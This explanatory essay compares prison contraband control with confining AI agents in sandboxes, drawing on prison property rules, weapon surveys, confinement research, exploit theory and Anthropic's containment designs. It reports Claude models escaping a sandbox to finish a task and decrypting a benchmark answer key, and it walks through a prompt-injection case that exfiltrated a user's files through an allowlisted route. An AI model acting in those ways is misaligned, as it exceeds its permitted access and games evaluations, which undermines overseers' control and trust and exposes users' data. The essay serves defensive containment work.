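# What contraband control in prisons teaches about containing resourceful agents

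## Prisons and AI sandboxes: the two problems side by side

Contraband control is the work of keeping weapons, drugs, phones, escape tools and other unauthorised goods out of prisoners' hands. It is hard because prisoners have plenty of time, strong reasons to want such things, and ingenuity in getting or making them. AI developers now have a similar task. They run AI agents (models that act through tools, for example by running code, editing files or using the web) inside sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, and they want each agent to do its job without reaching anything outside. Computer scientists have used the words "confinement" and "escape" for this kind of problem for more than fifty years. Whether developers can learn more than vocabulary from prisons depends on the details of both settings.

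### What the law counts as contraband

Under US federal law, administrative rules prohibit nearly everything in prisons by default, and a criminal statute sets penalties for the dangerous items.

The broadest rule dates from 1948 and is one sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Traffic in Contraband Articles in Federal Penal and Correctional Institutions*. Nobody may bring "anything whatsoever" onto the grounds of a federal prison, or take anything out, without the knowledge and consent of the warden. The rule doesn't list forbidden items, so a birthday card needs the warden's consent just as a pistol does.

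The rules on what a prisoner may own work the same way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inmate Property* part, a prisoner may ordinarily keep only what staff allowed at admission, what the prison issued, what the prisoner bought in the commissary (the prison shop), and what staff approved for delivery by post or other means. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Personal Property* (2026) limits even permitted goods, allowing one watch, 25 loose photographs and no article worth more than $100. It also bans anything that staff could not search without destroying it.

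Staff then sort contraband into two types. Hard contraband threatens security and is ordinarily never approved. It includes weapons, intoxicants, currency and, in the 2026 policy, rope, flammable liquids and medicine held by someone without a prescription for it. Nuisance contraband includes things the prison itself sold or issued. Altered clothing, spoiled food and a pile of newspapers too big to store neatly all count, so an object can become contraband while sitting in its owner's locker. Staff keep hard contraband for disciplinary action or prosecution and then destroy it. A prisoner who can prove ownership of a nuisance item within seven days can usually have it posted to an outside address.

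(The Bureau's general definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, is narrower. It covers prohibited material that can reasonably be expected to cause injury or to harm safety, security or good order. A harmless but unauthorised paperback might escape that wording. The everyday sense of the word, anything a prisoner holds without authorisation, is closer to how the property rules work.)

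The criminal layer is section 1791 of the U.S. Code's *Prisons* (2023) chapter. It makes it a crime to provide a "prohibited object" to a prisoner, and a crime for a prisoner to make, possess or obtain one. The maximum sentence depends on the object:

| Object | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Narcotics, methamphetamine, LSD, PCP | 20 years |
| Firearms, destructive devices, most other drugs in the two strictest legal schedules | 10 years |
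| Other weapons, ammunition, escape tools, marijuana, drugs in the third schedule | 5 years |
| Phones, currency, alcohol, remaining controlled substances | 1 year |
| Any other object that threatens order, security, or a person's life, health or safety | 6 months |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prison Offenses* manual describes these penalties as matching how dangerous the item is, although Congress set a heavier penalty for heroin than for a gun.

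Older versions of the section show how hard it is to write such a list. Between 1984 and 1986 it covered any object that "may be used" as a weapon, and its last category was "any other object". Congress then narrowed both, so that an object now has to be designed or intended as a weapon, and the last category covers only things that pose a threat. The old wording is closer to how an officer has to look at a cell, since many ordinary objects may be used as weapons, but as a definition of a crime it would cover most of the furniture. Congress did not list phones separately until 2010. Before that, only the catch-all, which the U.S. Department of Justice calls a "residual or omnibus clause", could cover them. The 1948 rule, written decades before anyone owned a mobile phone, already covered them.

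### Agents and the boxes they run in

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user asks for next week's weather in a spreadsheet. A program around the model, called the runtime, sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to a weather service. The runtime makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back, and the model then asks for the spreadsheet to be written. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on steps. Because the model only produces text and the runtime carries out each action, developers can put a barrier between the model's request and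 the action.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes four barriers of different strengths that the company uses for its Claude models. A process sandbox uses the operating system to restrict one program. In its sandbox, the coding agent Claude Code can read files and write inside its project folder, but has no network access by default. A container gives a program what looks like its own filesystem on a machine it shares with other programs. Claude's chat website runs code in a container, and the files disappear when the session ends. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer, with its own operating-system kernel. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access the folder its user selects and almost nothing else on the real computer. The fourth barrier, an egress proxy, checks outgoing traffic against a list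 of permitted destinations, called an allowlist, and blocks everything else.

Anthropic identifies three sources of the harm these barriers must prevent. The first is user misuse, in which a person tells the agent to do something harmful, either out of malice or without understanding the command. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The company has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The third is outside attackers, who may break into the software around the agent or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Section 1791 covers the prisoner, who corresponds to the misbehaving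 model, and the person who supplies the prisoner, who corresponds to the outside attacker. The misusing user has no exact counterpart, but the closest is probably a corrupt or careless officer.

A hard boundary works the same way whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. If passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, they can't be stolen from it. Similarly, an officer who finds a rope can confiscate it without knowing what the prisoner meant to do with it. Training and filters, by contrast, shape only what a model tends to do. On a test of resistance to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Those are good results, but they also show that patience helps attackers, and prison staff have a lot of experience with patient adversaries.

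### From confined programs to El Chapo

The first program to need confinement, in the technical sense, was ordinary business software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He pointed out that the program could write to a file that its owner can read, send a message, or hide a few bits of information in the bill. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, so that another program could read a message in the changes of speed. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, meaning one that nobody built to carry information, and noted that it works however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

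Total isolation, where a confined program calls no other program, would prevent leaks, but Lampson thought it "quite impractical" because even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson instead required that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined too. The trusted part of the system must then find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. If blocking a channel would take too many resources, designers can limit how much leaks through it instead. Lampson did not mention prisons, but they make a similar compromise, since a prison with no post, visits or deliveries would be easy to keep free of contraband but could not operate.

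Lampson's program had no aims of its own, and the danger came from its owner. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considered a much more dangerous program. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the confinement problem for AI and proposed a protocol for holding a superintelligent machine. It claimed only that tighter confinement might delay the harm while people got some good out of the machine. When the paper reached print in 2012, the journalist Jeremy Hsu wrote about "the AI prison problem" in Live Science's *Humanity Must 'Jail' Dangerous AI to Avoid Doom, Expert Says*. The suggested measures included a virtual machine, no internet connection, and answers in multiple-choice form only, because an AI in free conversation might befriend, bribe or blackmail its guard. Yampolskiy also pointed out that nobody can fully test such a prison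 until the superintelligence exists, so he thought the best plan was to confine weaker systems first and update the measures as those systems improve.

The evidence about guards was thin. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes games in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to persuade another, over text chat, to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky ran five of these games and Justin Corwin ran 26, and each won many but not all of them. Yudkowsky never published his conversations. The games show that some people can be talked into releasing the AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

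Yampolskiy's later *On Controllability of AI* (2020) concludes that powerful AI is uncontainable. It draws partly on *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Yampolskiy notes that this result holds only for arbitrary programs. It also matters less to a sandbox than the title suggests, because a sandbox with no network connection stops an upload without anyone deciding whether the upload is harmful, much as a warden can refuse a parcel without predicting its use. The proof does rule out a perfect inspector, which prisons have never had either.

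Engineering work came more slowly. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for sandboxing software that would resist hacking and social engineering from inside the container. *Guillotine* (2025), a software design for isolating malicious models, was to its authors' knowledge the first work to describe AI confinement in fine-grained systems detail.

Said (2023) makes the comparison most directly, in a blog post titled *The El Chapo model of AI containment*. To explain how software confined to a computer could do much damage, he pointed to Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who kept running the Sinaloa drug cartel from a Mexican prison and bribed nearly everyone in it before escaping. Said argued that AI systems of the time had weaker security than that prison. Anyone on the internet could start a conversation with an AI, while El Chapo could talk to only a few outsiders. Prisoners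 could not read the internet, but the models had been trained on nearly all of it. There was also only one El Chapo, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it up. Said challenged readers to explain why a powerful agent should ever get weaker security than El Chapo did, and doubted that anyone could.

This does show that some confined people have managed to act through others. But El Chapo arrived in prison with a cartel and a fortune, and the Colorado supermax where he is now has so far held him. Said offers that supermax as the standard to aim for. The same man fared very differently in two prisons, so the details of how a prison works must matter a great deal, and the post doesn't discuss them. Practice since 2023 has become more permissive in some cases and more cautious in others. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access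 to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because of the damage it could do.

### When a prison lesson transfers

It is easy to draw up a table of counterparts:

| Prison | Sandbox |
|---|---|
| Prisoner | The AI agent |
| Guard | The runtime that carries out or refuses each action, and any person or program watching |
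| Cell | Process sandbox, container or virtual machine |
| Gate | Egress proxy |
| Visitor or letter | Web pages, files and tool results that the agent reads |
| Shop | The tools and software packages that the developer supplies |

Pirch and colleagues made a similar table for operating systems, with the model as the untrusted user and the runtime as the kernel. They then examined which established defences carry over directly, which need adapting, and which abilities of agents stay insecure whatever one does. The comparison with prisons needs the same caution. A prison lesson transfers only if the sandbox shares the features that make it true in prison.

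When a prisoner pays to post belongings from one federal prison to another, the Federal Bureau of Prisons requires a particular form inside the box and a security stamp on it, with a staff member's initials and the code of the sending prison. Arriving by an approved route does not prove that a parcel is legitimate, so staff should check who sent each item. This is true in prison because the route has to stay open, a smuggler's box can look just like a legitimate one, and somebody gains by slipping one in.

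A flaw that an outsider reported to Anthropic had all of these elements. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them. An attacker could plant a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy checked the destination and let the files through because it was on the list. So the lesson from prisons applies here too, and the fix is much like the stamp. A new proxy inside the virtual machine passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The proxy has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from anyone else's.

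Other lessons from prisons do not apply to AI agents. Under section 1791 of the U.S. Code, a prisoner's sentence for contraband starts only after the current one ends. That can deter a person who expects to be released. It would not deter an agent whose container disappears at the end of the session, because the agent has no release date to delay.

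## How permitted objects become weapons and tools

Prisoners in the King County jail in Seattle get tablets so that they can read legal papers, make phone calls and watch films. According to KIRO 7's *King County Jail inmates are turning tablets into weapons, corrections guild warns* (2026), some prisoners break the tablets on purpose, turn the parts into weapons and tattoo guns, and use the batteries to light drugs. On July 10 a prisoner on the way to a state hospital tried to stab officers with a weapon made from tablet parts, and injured one of them in the leg. (The account comes from the officers' guild, which wants some prisoners to lose their tablets and so has a reason to stress the danger.)

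The jail approved tablets for their screens and software, but each tablet also gave prisoners glass, metal and a charged battery, which could be made into a blade or a lighter. Designers call any use that an object makes possible an affordance, whether or not anyone intended it. Officers usually approve an object with one affordance in mind, but prisoners can use the others too.

Some permitted objects can be used as weapons without being altered. *Cork Prison inmate pleads guilty to assaulting officer with plastic plate* (Heylin, 2026) describes an Irish prisoner who punched and kicked an officer and attacked him or her with a plate. The officer missed five weeks of work. The punches and kicks may have done most of the harm, but an officer searching for weapons would have had no reason to confiscate the plate.

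### What staff find and what injures people

Lincoln, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Inmate-made weapons in prison facilities*, tried to count such weapons. They invited all 50 US states to take part, and 13 agreed. From the 187 medium- and maximum-security prisons in those states they drew a random sample of 101, and 70 prisons in ten states replied. At each one an employee went through 12 months of incident reports from 2002–03 and listed the weapons that staff had confiscated or that prisoners had used to injure someone, with the material and its source. The total came to 1,326 weapons:

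| Weapon | Injured staff | Injured a prisoner | Confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club | 20 (54%) | 43 (21%) | 73 (7%) |
| Dagger | 4 (11%) | 16 (8%) | 292 (27%) |
| Razor | 4 (11%) | 23 (11%) | 242 (22%) |
| Shank (homemade knife) | 3 (8%) | 62 (31%) | 364 (34%) |
| Sap (a weight on a flexible handle) | 1 (3%) | 34 (17%) | 99 (9%) |
| Hot substance, other or unknown | 5 (14%) | 25 (12%) | 16 (1%) |
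| Total | 37 | 203 | 1,086 |

Most of the weapons staff confiscated were blades, but most staff injuries came from clubs. Many of the clubs were unaltered ordinary objects, such as pitchers, hot pots and broom handles. Brooms or dustpans account for 15 of the 37 staff injuries. Lincoln and colleagues call these objects weapons of opportunity. They are recorded as weapons only after someone has used them to hurt someone. Lincoln and colleagues also suggest that prisoners may have made some of the blades for defence or intimidation rather than attack.

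The staff figures are weak evidence, though, because many of the injuries came from one fight. According to a longer draft of the same paper, included in Biermann's *Improving Correctional Officer Safety* (2007), 18 of the 37 injured staff worked at one prison, and 14 of them were hurt in a single melee. If the prisoners in that melee grabbed brooms, it could explain most of the broom figure. The injuries to prisoners are more numerous and show a weaker version of the same pattern. Clubs made up 7% of confiscated weapons but 21% of those that hurt a prisoner.

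Prisoners' accounts provide another check on records of finds. In *Prisoners’ Perceived Violence and Hair Regulation in Hong Kong Prisons*, 33.8% of the men had seen somebody use a cup or tumbler in a fight and 30.2% had seen a pen used, compared with 17.4% for a sharpened toothbrush. Several men may have seen the same fight, so these percentages don't show how often each object was used. But a witness has no reason to leave out a cup because it isn't contraband, and the order is what one would expect if records of finds undercount everyday objects.

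Lincoln and colleagues also found that the most common known source of material was the prison shop, which supplied 277 of the confiscated weapons (26%) and 60 of those that injured prisoners (30%). Staff could not name a source for 39% of the confiscated weapons. Of the rest, about three quarters came from the shop, the kitchen, the housing areas, maintenance, the offices or the items that the prison issues to everybody, so the prison itself had supplied most of the traceable material, knowingly or not.

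According to the paper's summary, issued items were the main source of weapons that injured staff, but only four of the 37 weapons came from issued items. Another four came from staff supplies, and the source of 22 was unknown. According to the longer draft, these were generally common items around the prison, which fits the idea of weapons of opportunity but gives no reason to worry more about issued items than about the rest.

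A survey of finds has more fundamental limits than small numbers. The number of recorded finds depends on both how many weapons there are and how hard staff look, so a prison with few finds may be safe or may just search badly. Prisons also differ in what they confiscate, and Lincoln and colleagues point out that burdensome paperwork gives officers a reason not to record a find. The states volunteered, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The survey also didn't count how many padlocks or razors the shops sold, so we can't tell whether padlocks are especially dangerous or just common, or what a prisoner would have picked up instead.

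These weapons also cause only a small share of officers' injuries. The survey found 1.0 weapon injury per 1,000 staff per year. A research review, *Profiling the Occupational Injuries Sustained by Custody Officers*, puts all non-fatal injuries at 15.9 to 44 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

The risk from a permitted object depends partly on the setting. Atlas (1983), in *Weapons Used in Prison Assault*, compared two medium-security and two high-security prisons in Florida and found that assaults varied greatly among them. Atlas attributed this mostly to how freely prisoners could move about to make weapons and to the security classification of each prison's inmates. Four prisons are too few to separate those two causes. Still, turning an object into a blade takes time and privacy, so the same toothbrush can pose quite different risks in two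 wings of a prison.

### Counting the combinations

A sap is a weapon made from a weight and something flexible to swing it with. A prison may have good reasons to permit each of these, and someone who approves objects one at a time will not see that the two can be combined into a sap.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the list of permitted items. If a prison permits 30 items, they form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 groups of three. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need a little over seven hours for the pairs and about 68 hours for the triples. The 27,405 groups of four would take more than eleven working weeks. If the prison then permits a 31st item, there are 30 new pairs and 435 new triples, although the person approving the item sees only one new object.

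This count is too high because nearly all the combinations are useless, but it also leaves out altered objects, hoards of the same object, and the building itself. Miscellaneous metal, some of it from ceiling vents and fences, was the most common material in the confiscated weapons, at 39%. A reviewer who had vetted every combination of goods in the shop would still have missed much of this metal.

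Reviewers do better to ask about each object's properties than to go through the combinations. They can ask whether it is rigid, whether it can be sharpened, and whether it holds heat. Thirty items and ten such questions make 300 answers. An engineer can then try to remove the dangerous property and keep the useful one, as Biermann's group did with toothbrushes and razors. This works as long as a few known properties account for most of the harm, which seems roughly true of what one person can do to another with the contents of a cell.

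It is much less true of software. A sandbox with 1,000 installed programs has 499,500 pairs of programs and about 166 million triples. Checking the triples alone, at a minute each, would take one reviewer 316 years of nonstop work. The reviewer also has no short list of dangerous properties to look for, comparable to "rigid" and "sharp", because copying a file can be harmless or disastrous depending on the file and where the copy goes.

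### Intruders who bring nothing with them

In many computer network break-ins, the intruder plants malicious software, which security products look for. An intruder who uses only what is already installed gives them much less to find. Security agencies call this living off the land. *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (US National Security Agency, 2024) describes it as using a system's existing tools rather than introducing malicious code.

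Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand published joint advice on the problem, CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024). According to Industrial Cyber's *Transnational cybersecurity agencies publish joint guidance on identifying, mitigating living-off-the-land techniques*, the agencies drew partly on investigations at organisations that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into. They found that attackers living off the land spend little or nothing on tools, and that even organisations with fairly mature security struggle to distinguish the technique from legitimate work.

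A prisoner can use the same broom to sweep or to hit someone, so inspecting the broom doesn't help, and somebody has to watch what the prisoner does with it. The Claude Cowork flaw was similar, because the user's files left by a route that the allowlist had to permit.

Attackers who live off the land use whole programs already on a system, but *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed that they can also combine short pieces of existing code.

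Attackers who found a flaw in a program used to send it their own instructions disguised as data and then make the program run them. Operating-system makers responded with a rule that worked much like a prison gate. Any region of memory could accept new data or hold code that runs, but never both. Attackers then turned to code that was already inside, especially the standard C library, which nearly every program on Unix systems loads. Defenders thought this was a lesser threat because they believed an attacker could only call the library's functions one after another, without the branching that real programs need. They also thought the library's maintainers could always delete the most dangerous functions.

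Shacham's attack strings together fragments of the library's code, typically two or three instructions long, instead of calling functions. A search of one version of the library found thousands of these fragments, and a small selection was enough to carry out any computation. Many were there by accident. Instructions for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs of the time, vary in length and have no gaps between them, so a processor that starts reading partway through one can find a different instruction. Shacham compares this to English without spaces or punctuation, where a reader who starts at different letters of "theaddress" can find "head" and "dress". Deleting functions therefore does little to stop the attack, because the library's maintainers didn't put the accidental fragments there deliberately and have no list of them.

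Shacham demonstrated the attack on one library for one family of processors, and proposed without proof that every large program contains enough fragments for it. That thesis has held up well. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues repeated the attack on a processor whose instructions all have the same length, which rules out the accidental words. Others extended it to at least four more processor families. Roemer and colleagues conclude that malicious computation is still possible when malicious code is kept out.

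They also describe the attack's limits. The attacker must first find a flaw that gives control of the program. Reusing existing code goes back to at least 1997. On most systems a little reuse is enough to switch off the memory rule, after which the attacker can run new code as before. Building everything out of fragments matters in practice only where nobody can switch the rule off, and they give the iPhone and a voting machine as examples.

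### Weird machines

The general theory behind such attacks is called the theory of "weird machines." Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the phrase to a 2009 talk, and *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) credits the idea to the security researcher Sergey Bratus. Dullien gave the precise definition in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

Dullien starts from the machine the programmer has in mind, which has a set of states and rules for moving between them. The real computer has many more states. Some match a state in the design, and Dullien calls these sane. Others are transitory, which means the computer passes through them between sane states. The rest are weird states, which mean nothing in the design. A bug or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state, and the program then keeps applying its usual rules to a situation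 they were not written for. Each input the attacker sends now triggers one of those rules, much as an instruction would, so the attacker has a new computer to program, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security guarantee of the original design.

Dullien tests this on a tiny server. It stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and reveals a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. An attacker should do no better than guessing among 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. Dullien then gives the attacker the unrealistic power to pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory.

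Dullien wrote the server in two ways. The faster version stores, next to each password and secret, the location of the next entry. By flipping one bit in one of those locations, an attacker can make the program treat other data as passwords, and after a few ordinary-looking requests it prints the defender's secret. The slower version keeps everything in a plain list and searches through it. Dullien proves that a flipped bit is nearly worthless against this version, because an attacker without it could gain as much with at most 10,000 extra requests. That many guesses would cover only a tiny fraction of the 4.3 billion possible values.

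An honest user could tell the two servers apart only by their speed. The attacker exploits the same stored locations that make one of them fast. Dullien thinks that complexity generally favours the attacker and that programs nobody can exploit are the exception, but the plain-list server shows that a programmer can sometimes build one on purpose.

Roemer and colleagues recommended control-flow integrity as a defence, which holds a program to the paths its author laid out. Dullien replies that even a perfect version would not make a program secure. The attack on the server is an example, because it changes data and leaves the program's code alone. A commentary in Communications of the ACM likewise argues that, without a theory of how a system's own mechanisms interact, no set of separate countermeasures will stop attackers who reuse them.

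*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) argues that TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has the potential for weird machines because it was given memory, arithmetic, conditions and repetition, so there is no single bug to patch. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) looks at platforms that chain AI models and other tools together. On these platforms, two processing stages that each work correctly can produce a weird machine when one feeds the other, even though neither produces one alone. Like the parts of a sap, each stage would pass if a reviewer tested it separately.

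### A broom handle and a programming shell

A check on what enters a prison or a computer's memory does not limit what people do with the things already inside. In both places, permitted things can also be combined to do harm, and it is hard to tell use from misuse by looking at the tool.

The comparison with prisons holds less well for the tools themselves. A prisoner can use a broom handle to hit someone or wedge a door, but no amount of ingenuity will turn its material into a phone. Developers often give an AI agent a shell, a program that runs whatever commands it receives. A shell with a programming language has no such limits on what it can compute, apart from memory and time, and the agent can use it to make more tools. Prisoners have fewer padlocks if the prison stops selling them, but an agent that loses its file-copying program can write another in seconds. Lincoln and colleagues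 advise prisons to pay special attention to the shop because prisons control what it sells. Developers also control which tools they give an agent, but removing other tools achieves little if the agent still has a shell.

An agent with a shell can run arbitrary computations from the start, because the developer wants it to, whereas Shacham's attacker needed a flaw and a lot of patience to get a program to run them. Living off the land is therefore the closer comparison for most of what an agent might do wrong. Weird machines matter more at the sandbox's boundary, where the agent would have to exploit the sandbox's own software.

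A shell can still be contained, because being able to run any computation doesn't give a process access to every file or network. Dullien objects to measuring danger by whether an attacker can run arbitrary computations, and instead defines an exploit by the security guarantee it breaks. A very simple tool can leak everything it can read if it has a network connection, and without one even an excellent upload program can't send files anywhere. So an agent's developer should ask which files, credentials and destinations a process can reach, whatever commands it runs. That again gives the developer a short list of questions, like the prison reviewer's questions about rigidity and heat.

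The answers are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and that software has weird states of its own. Dullien's two servers are a reason to keep it small and plain, even if it runs more slowly. Developers have one advantage over prison staff, because the runtime handles every command the model sends and can record them all, while no prison can record every movement of a prisoner's hands. But if a command starts a long script, the record may show only that the script ran, and the developer needs separate monitoring inside the sandbox to learn what it did.

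## Lists of what is allowed

Once a developer knows which files, credentials and destinations an agent needs, they can put them on an allowlist. Prisons have similar lists of the property prisoners may keep. Prisoners have had decades to look for gaps in these lists, and many of the detailed rules seem to have been written to close gaps they found.

### How a property list works

The Director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons approves the items that prisoners may keep in every US federal prison, and each warden lists in writing anything else allowed at their own prison. The prison shop marks these extra items "for local use only", and a prisoner who transfers has to mail them to an outside address and pay the postage. The Arizona Department of Corrections says that only its Director can change its property list.

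HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) sets the rules for England and Wales in its *Prisoners’ Property Policy Framework* (2022). Each prison has its own list of permitted items, and prisoners can earn extra ones through good behaviour. Under HMPPS's *Retail Policy Framework*, managers at each prison also choose the shop's stock from a longer national list, and prisoners who want something else have to ask for a special order.

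Both systems limit quantities. A federal prisoner may have one radio or one MP3 player but not both, and wardens limit shop goods and newspapers according to the storage space available. In England and Wales, everything a prisoner owns, in the cell or in storage, must fit into two boxes of 70 by 55 by 25 centimetres, plus half a box for consumables. That comes to about 240 litres, a limit an officer can check without deciding what each object is for.

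Many rules also restrict who may sell an item. Federal prisoners can buy athletic shoes only from the prison shop, and religious items only from the shop or from a catalogue that a chaplain has approved. Their families can send only medical devices and clothes for the day of release. Arizona lets approved visitors provide packages for some prisoners, but the goods must come directly from the vendor, so the visitor cannot add anything to the box.

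Staff then have to record who owns what. Federal staff list a prisoner's property on a form, and the form or a shop receipt counts as proof of ownership. In England and Wales the law requires an inventory, which staff keep on property cards and update whenever something changes. The cards cover catalogue purchases, loans from the chaplaincy, gifts between prisoners and the numbers of the seals on stored bags. Staff describe only what they can see, so they record a gold ring as "yellow metal". HM Inspectorate of Prisons also expects staff to put security marks on valuables before issuing them (*Unpacking prisoner property*, 2026). With good records, an officer who finds a radio in a prisoner's cell can tell that it belongs to someone else and ask why it is there.

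Workshop tools need a different kind of rule, because prisoners have to use them but must not keep them. Workshops commonly hang each tool over its painted outline, so that a missing tool is obvious, and staff count the tools before anyone leaves. Federal policy treats any knife or tool as hard contraband unless staff provided it under the official procedures. Permission to use a tool therefore applies only to a particular person, place and time. For example, a prisoner may use a chisel at a workbench but commits a serious offence by having the same chisel in a cell.

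Some prisoners need things that the ordinary limits would exclude. Federal prisoners may have wheelchairs, hearing aids and artificial limbs if these are medically necessary and the prison's health administrator approves. Wardens must allow religious items unless these threaten security or the orderly running of the prison. Boxes of legal papers don't count towards the two boxes a prisoner may normally take when transferred. The exemptions in England and Wales cover legal papers, religious texts, disability aids, baby equipment, items that help transgender prisoners live in their gender, one musical instrument and, in prisons that allow birds, one birdcage.

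### What gets past a property list

Prisoners use postage stamps to write home, but a large number of stamps can also serve as money. Federal policy therefore treats stamps above the prison's limit as negotiable instruments, and staff process them as contraband. A list that permits "stamps" without limiting the number would not account for their use as money.

Montana's Department of Corrections has tried to cover second uses with a general clause. Its *Inmate Property* procedure classifies anything that a prisoner could use as a weapon, or make into one, as contraband. Like the old federal wording about objects that "may be used" as weapons, this covers far too much for officers to enforce literally, even before anyone combines permitted items. In practice, the clause probably lets officers confiscate a permitted object that looks suspicious, which is useful but relies on their judgment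 rather than on a list.

Exemptions create a different problem, because they give smugglers a reason to make other things look exempt. Federal staff must label each box of legal papers, and any other item in the box cancels the exemption. If a prisoner going to a medical facility wants to take a large quantity of legal papers, staff ask the Bureau's lawyers whether a court case justifies it. Religious objects can be harder to check. Some tefillin, the small boxes of scripture that many Jews wear for prayer, cannot go through an X-ray machine, so staff consult the chaplain. In England and Wales, governors must be satisfied that exempt baby equipment does not get in the way of searches. These rules show that officials worry about people using exemptions to smuggle, but they don't show how often it happens.

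Strictness also causes problems. A prisoner at Winchester told HM Inspectorate of Prisons about waiting more than three weeks for glasses, with blurred sight and headaches. Prisoners in England and Wales may have glasses, but these were stuck in reception. Only 22% of the prisoners surveyed in 2024–25 said they could get their stored property promptly when they needed it. The inspectorate also notes that exemptions for minority groups can look like favouritism to everyone else.

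A list can also fail when every item on it is harmless but a prisoner collects too many. The Federal Bureau of Prisons has raised the monthly spending limit in its shops from $360 to $460, which allows purchases of $5,520 a year. A spending limit slows the flow of goods into a cell but doesn't cap how much builds up there, so prisons need a separate limit on the total. In Montana, a prisoner's belongings must fit in two grey totes, a box for hobby materials and a box for toiletries, and anything that doesn't fit is contraband. HMPPS tells staff to consider what a prisoner already has before they approve another purchase, and expects governors to have the volume of prisoners' belongings checked regularly. But staff may not throw things away against a prisoner's wishes just because the boxes are full.

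All of these limits depend on officers enforcing them, which is tedious. A federal officer who confiscates personal property has to inventory it, give the prisoner a copy of the inventory and wait for any proof of ownership. Before destroying an item, the prison ordinarily waits thirty days, and a second member of staff has to witness the destruction. Many officers would probably not bother over an extra stack of magazines, and on any one occasion that may be good judgement. But if it happens every week, prisoners learn that the real limit is higher than the written one, and an officer who has overlooked one thing will find it harder to object to the next.

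The evidence that enforcement is uneven is better than the evidence about why. The prisons ombudsman for England and Wales analysed 5,610 property complaints from 2019 to 2024 and found that staff sometimes confiscated things from new arrivals that the previous prison had permitted. A prisoner at Rye Hill complained that some men got permitted items while others did not "because your face don't fit". Some of these differences may reflect local risks, since a high-security prison has good reasons to refuse things that an open prison allows. A prisoner who moves between them may see only the inconsistency.

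### An agent's lists

A user might ask Claude Code to update a software library, run a project's tests and upload the result to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Several lists of what is allowed would apply to this request. Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing* describes most of them.

Before any tool runs, Claude Code checks the permission rules, which determine which tools Claude may use. If the rules allow a command, it starts inside the sandbox, and so does any program it launches. But the sandbox covers only these commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on the permission rules instead, and when Claude controls the screen, it acts on the user's real desktop.

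Claude Code uses an allowlist for writing and a list of exclusions for reading. By default, a command can write only in the project folder but can read almost the whole computer. A cautious user can block reading of the whole home folder, then allow the project folder again. The operating system enforces these limits, so a script can't escape them by starting another program.

Folders can have second uses too. If a folder contains programs or start-up settings that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, permission to write there is also permission to change what runs outside. A folder may also contain a link to another location, so the software has to check where the link leads before allowing access. Claude Cowork divides the permission further and can open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing but not deleting.

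The command needs the network to download the library, and its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox. If the requested site isn't on the list of approved domains, Claude Code asks the user, who can refuse, allow it once or add it to the list permanently. Administrators can instead set it to refuse automatically. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the folder and network limits depend on each other. An agent with an open network could send out any secret it can read, and an agent with open folders could change the system to gain network access.

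Uploading the finished work takes a credential, such as a password or a key. In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the program inside has a substitute with limited powers. A proxy attaches the real credential only after checking the substitute and confirming that the upload is going to the branch (the line of development) that the user set up. The credential is more like the workshop chisel than the prisoner's radio, because the agent can use it for one job but never owns it.

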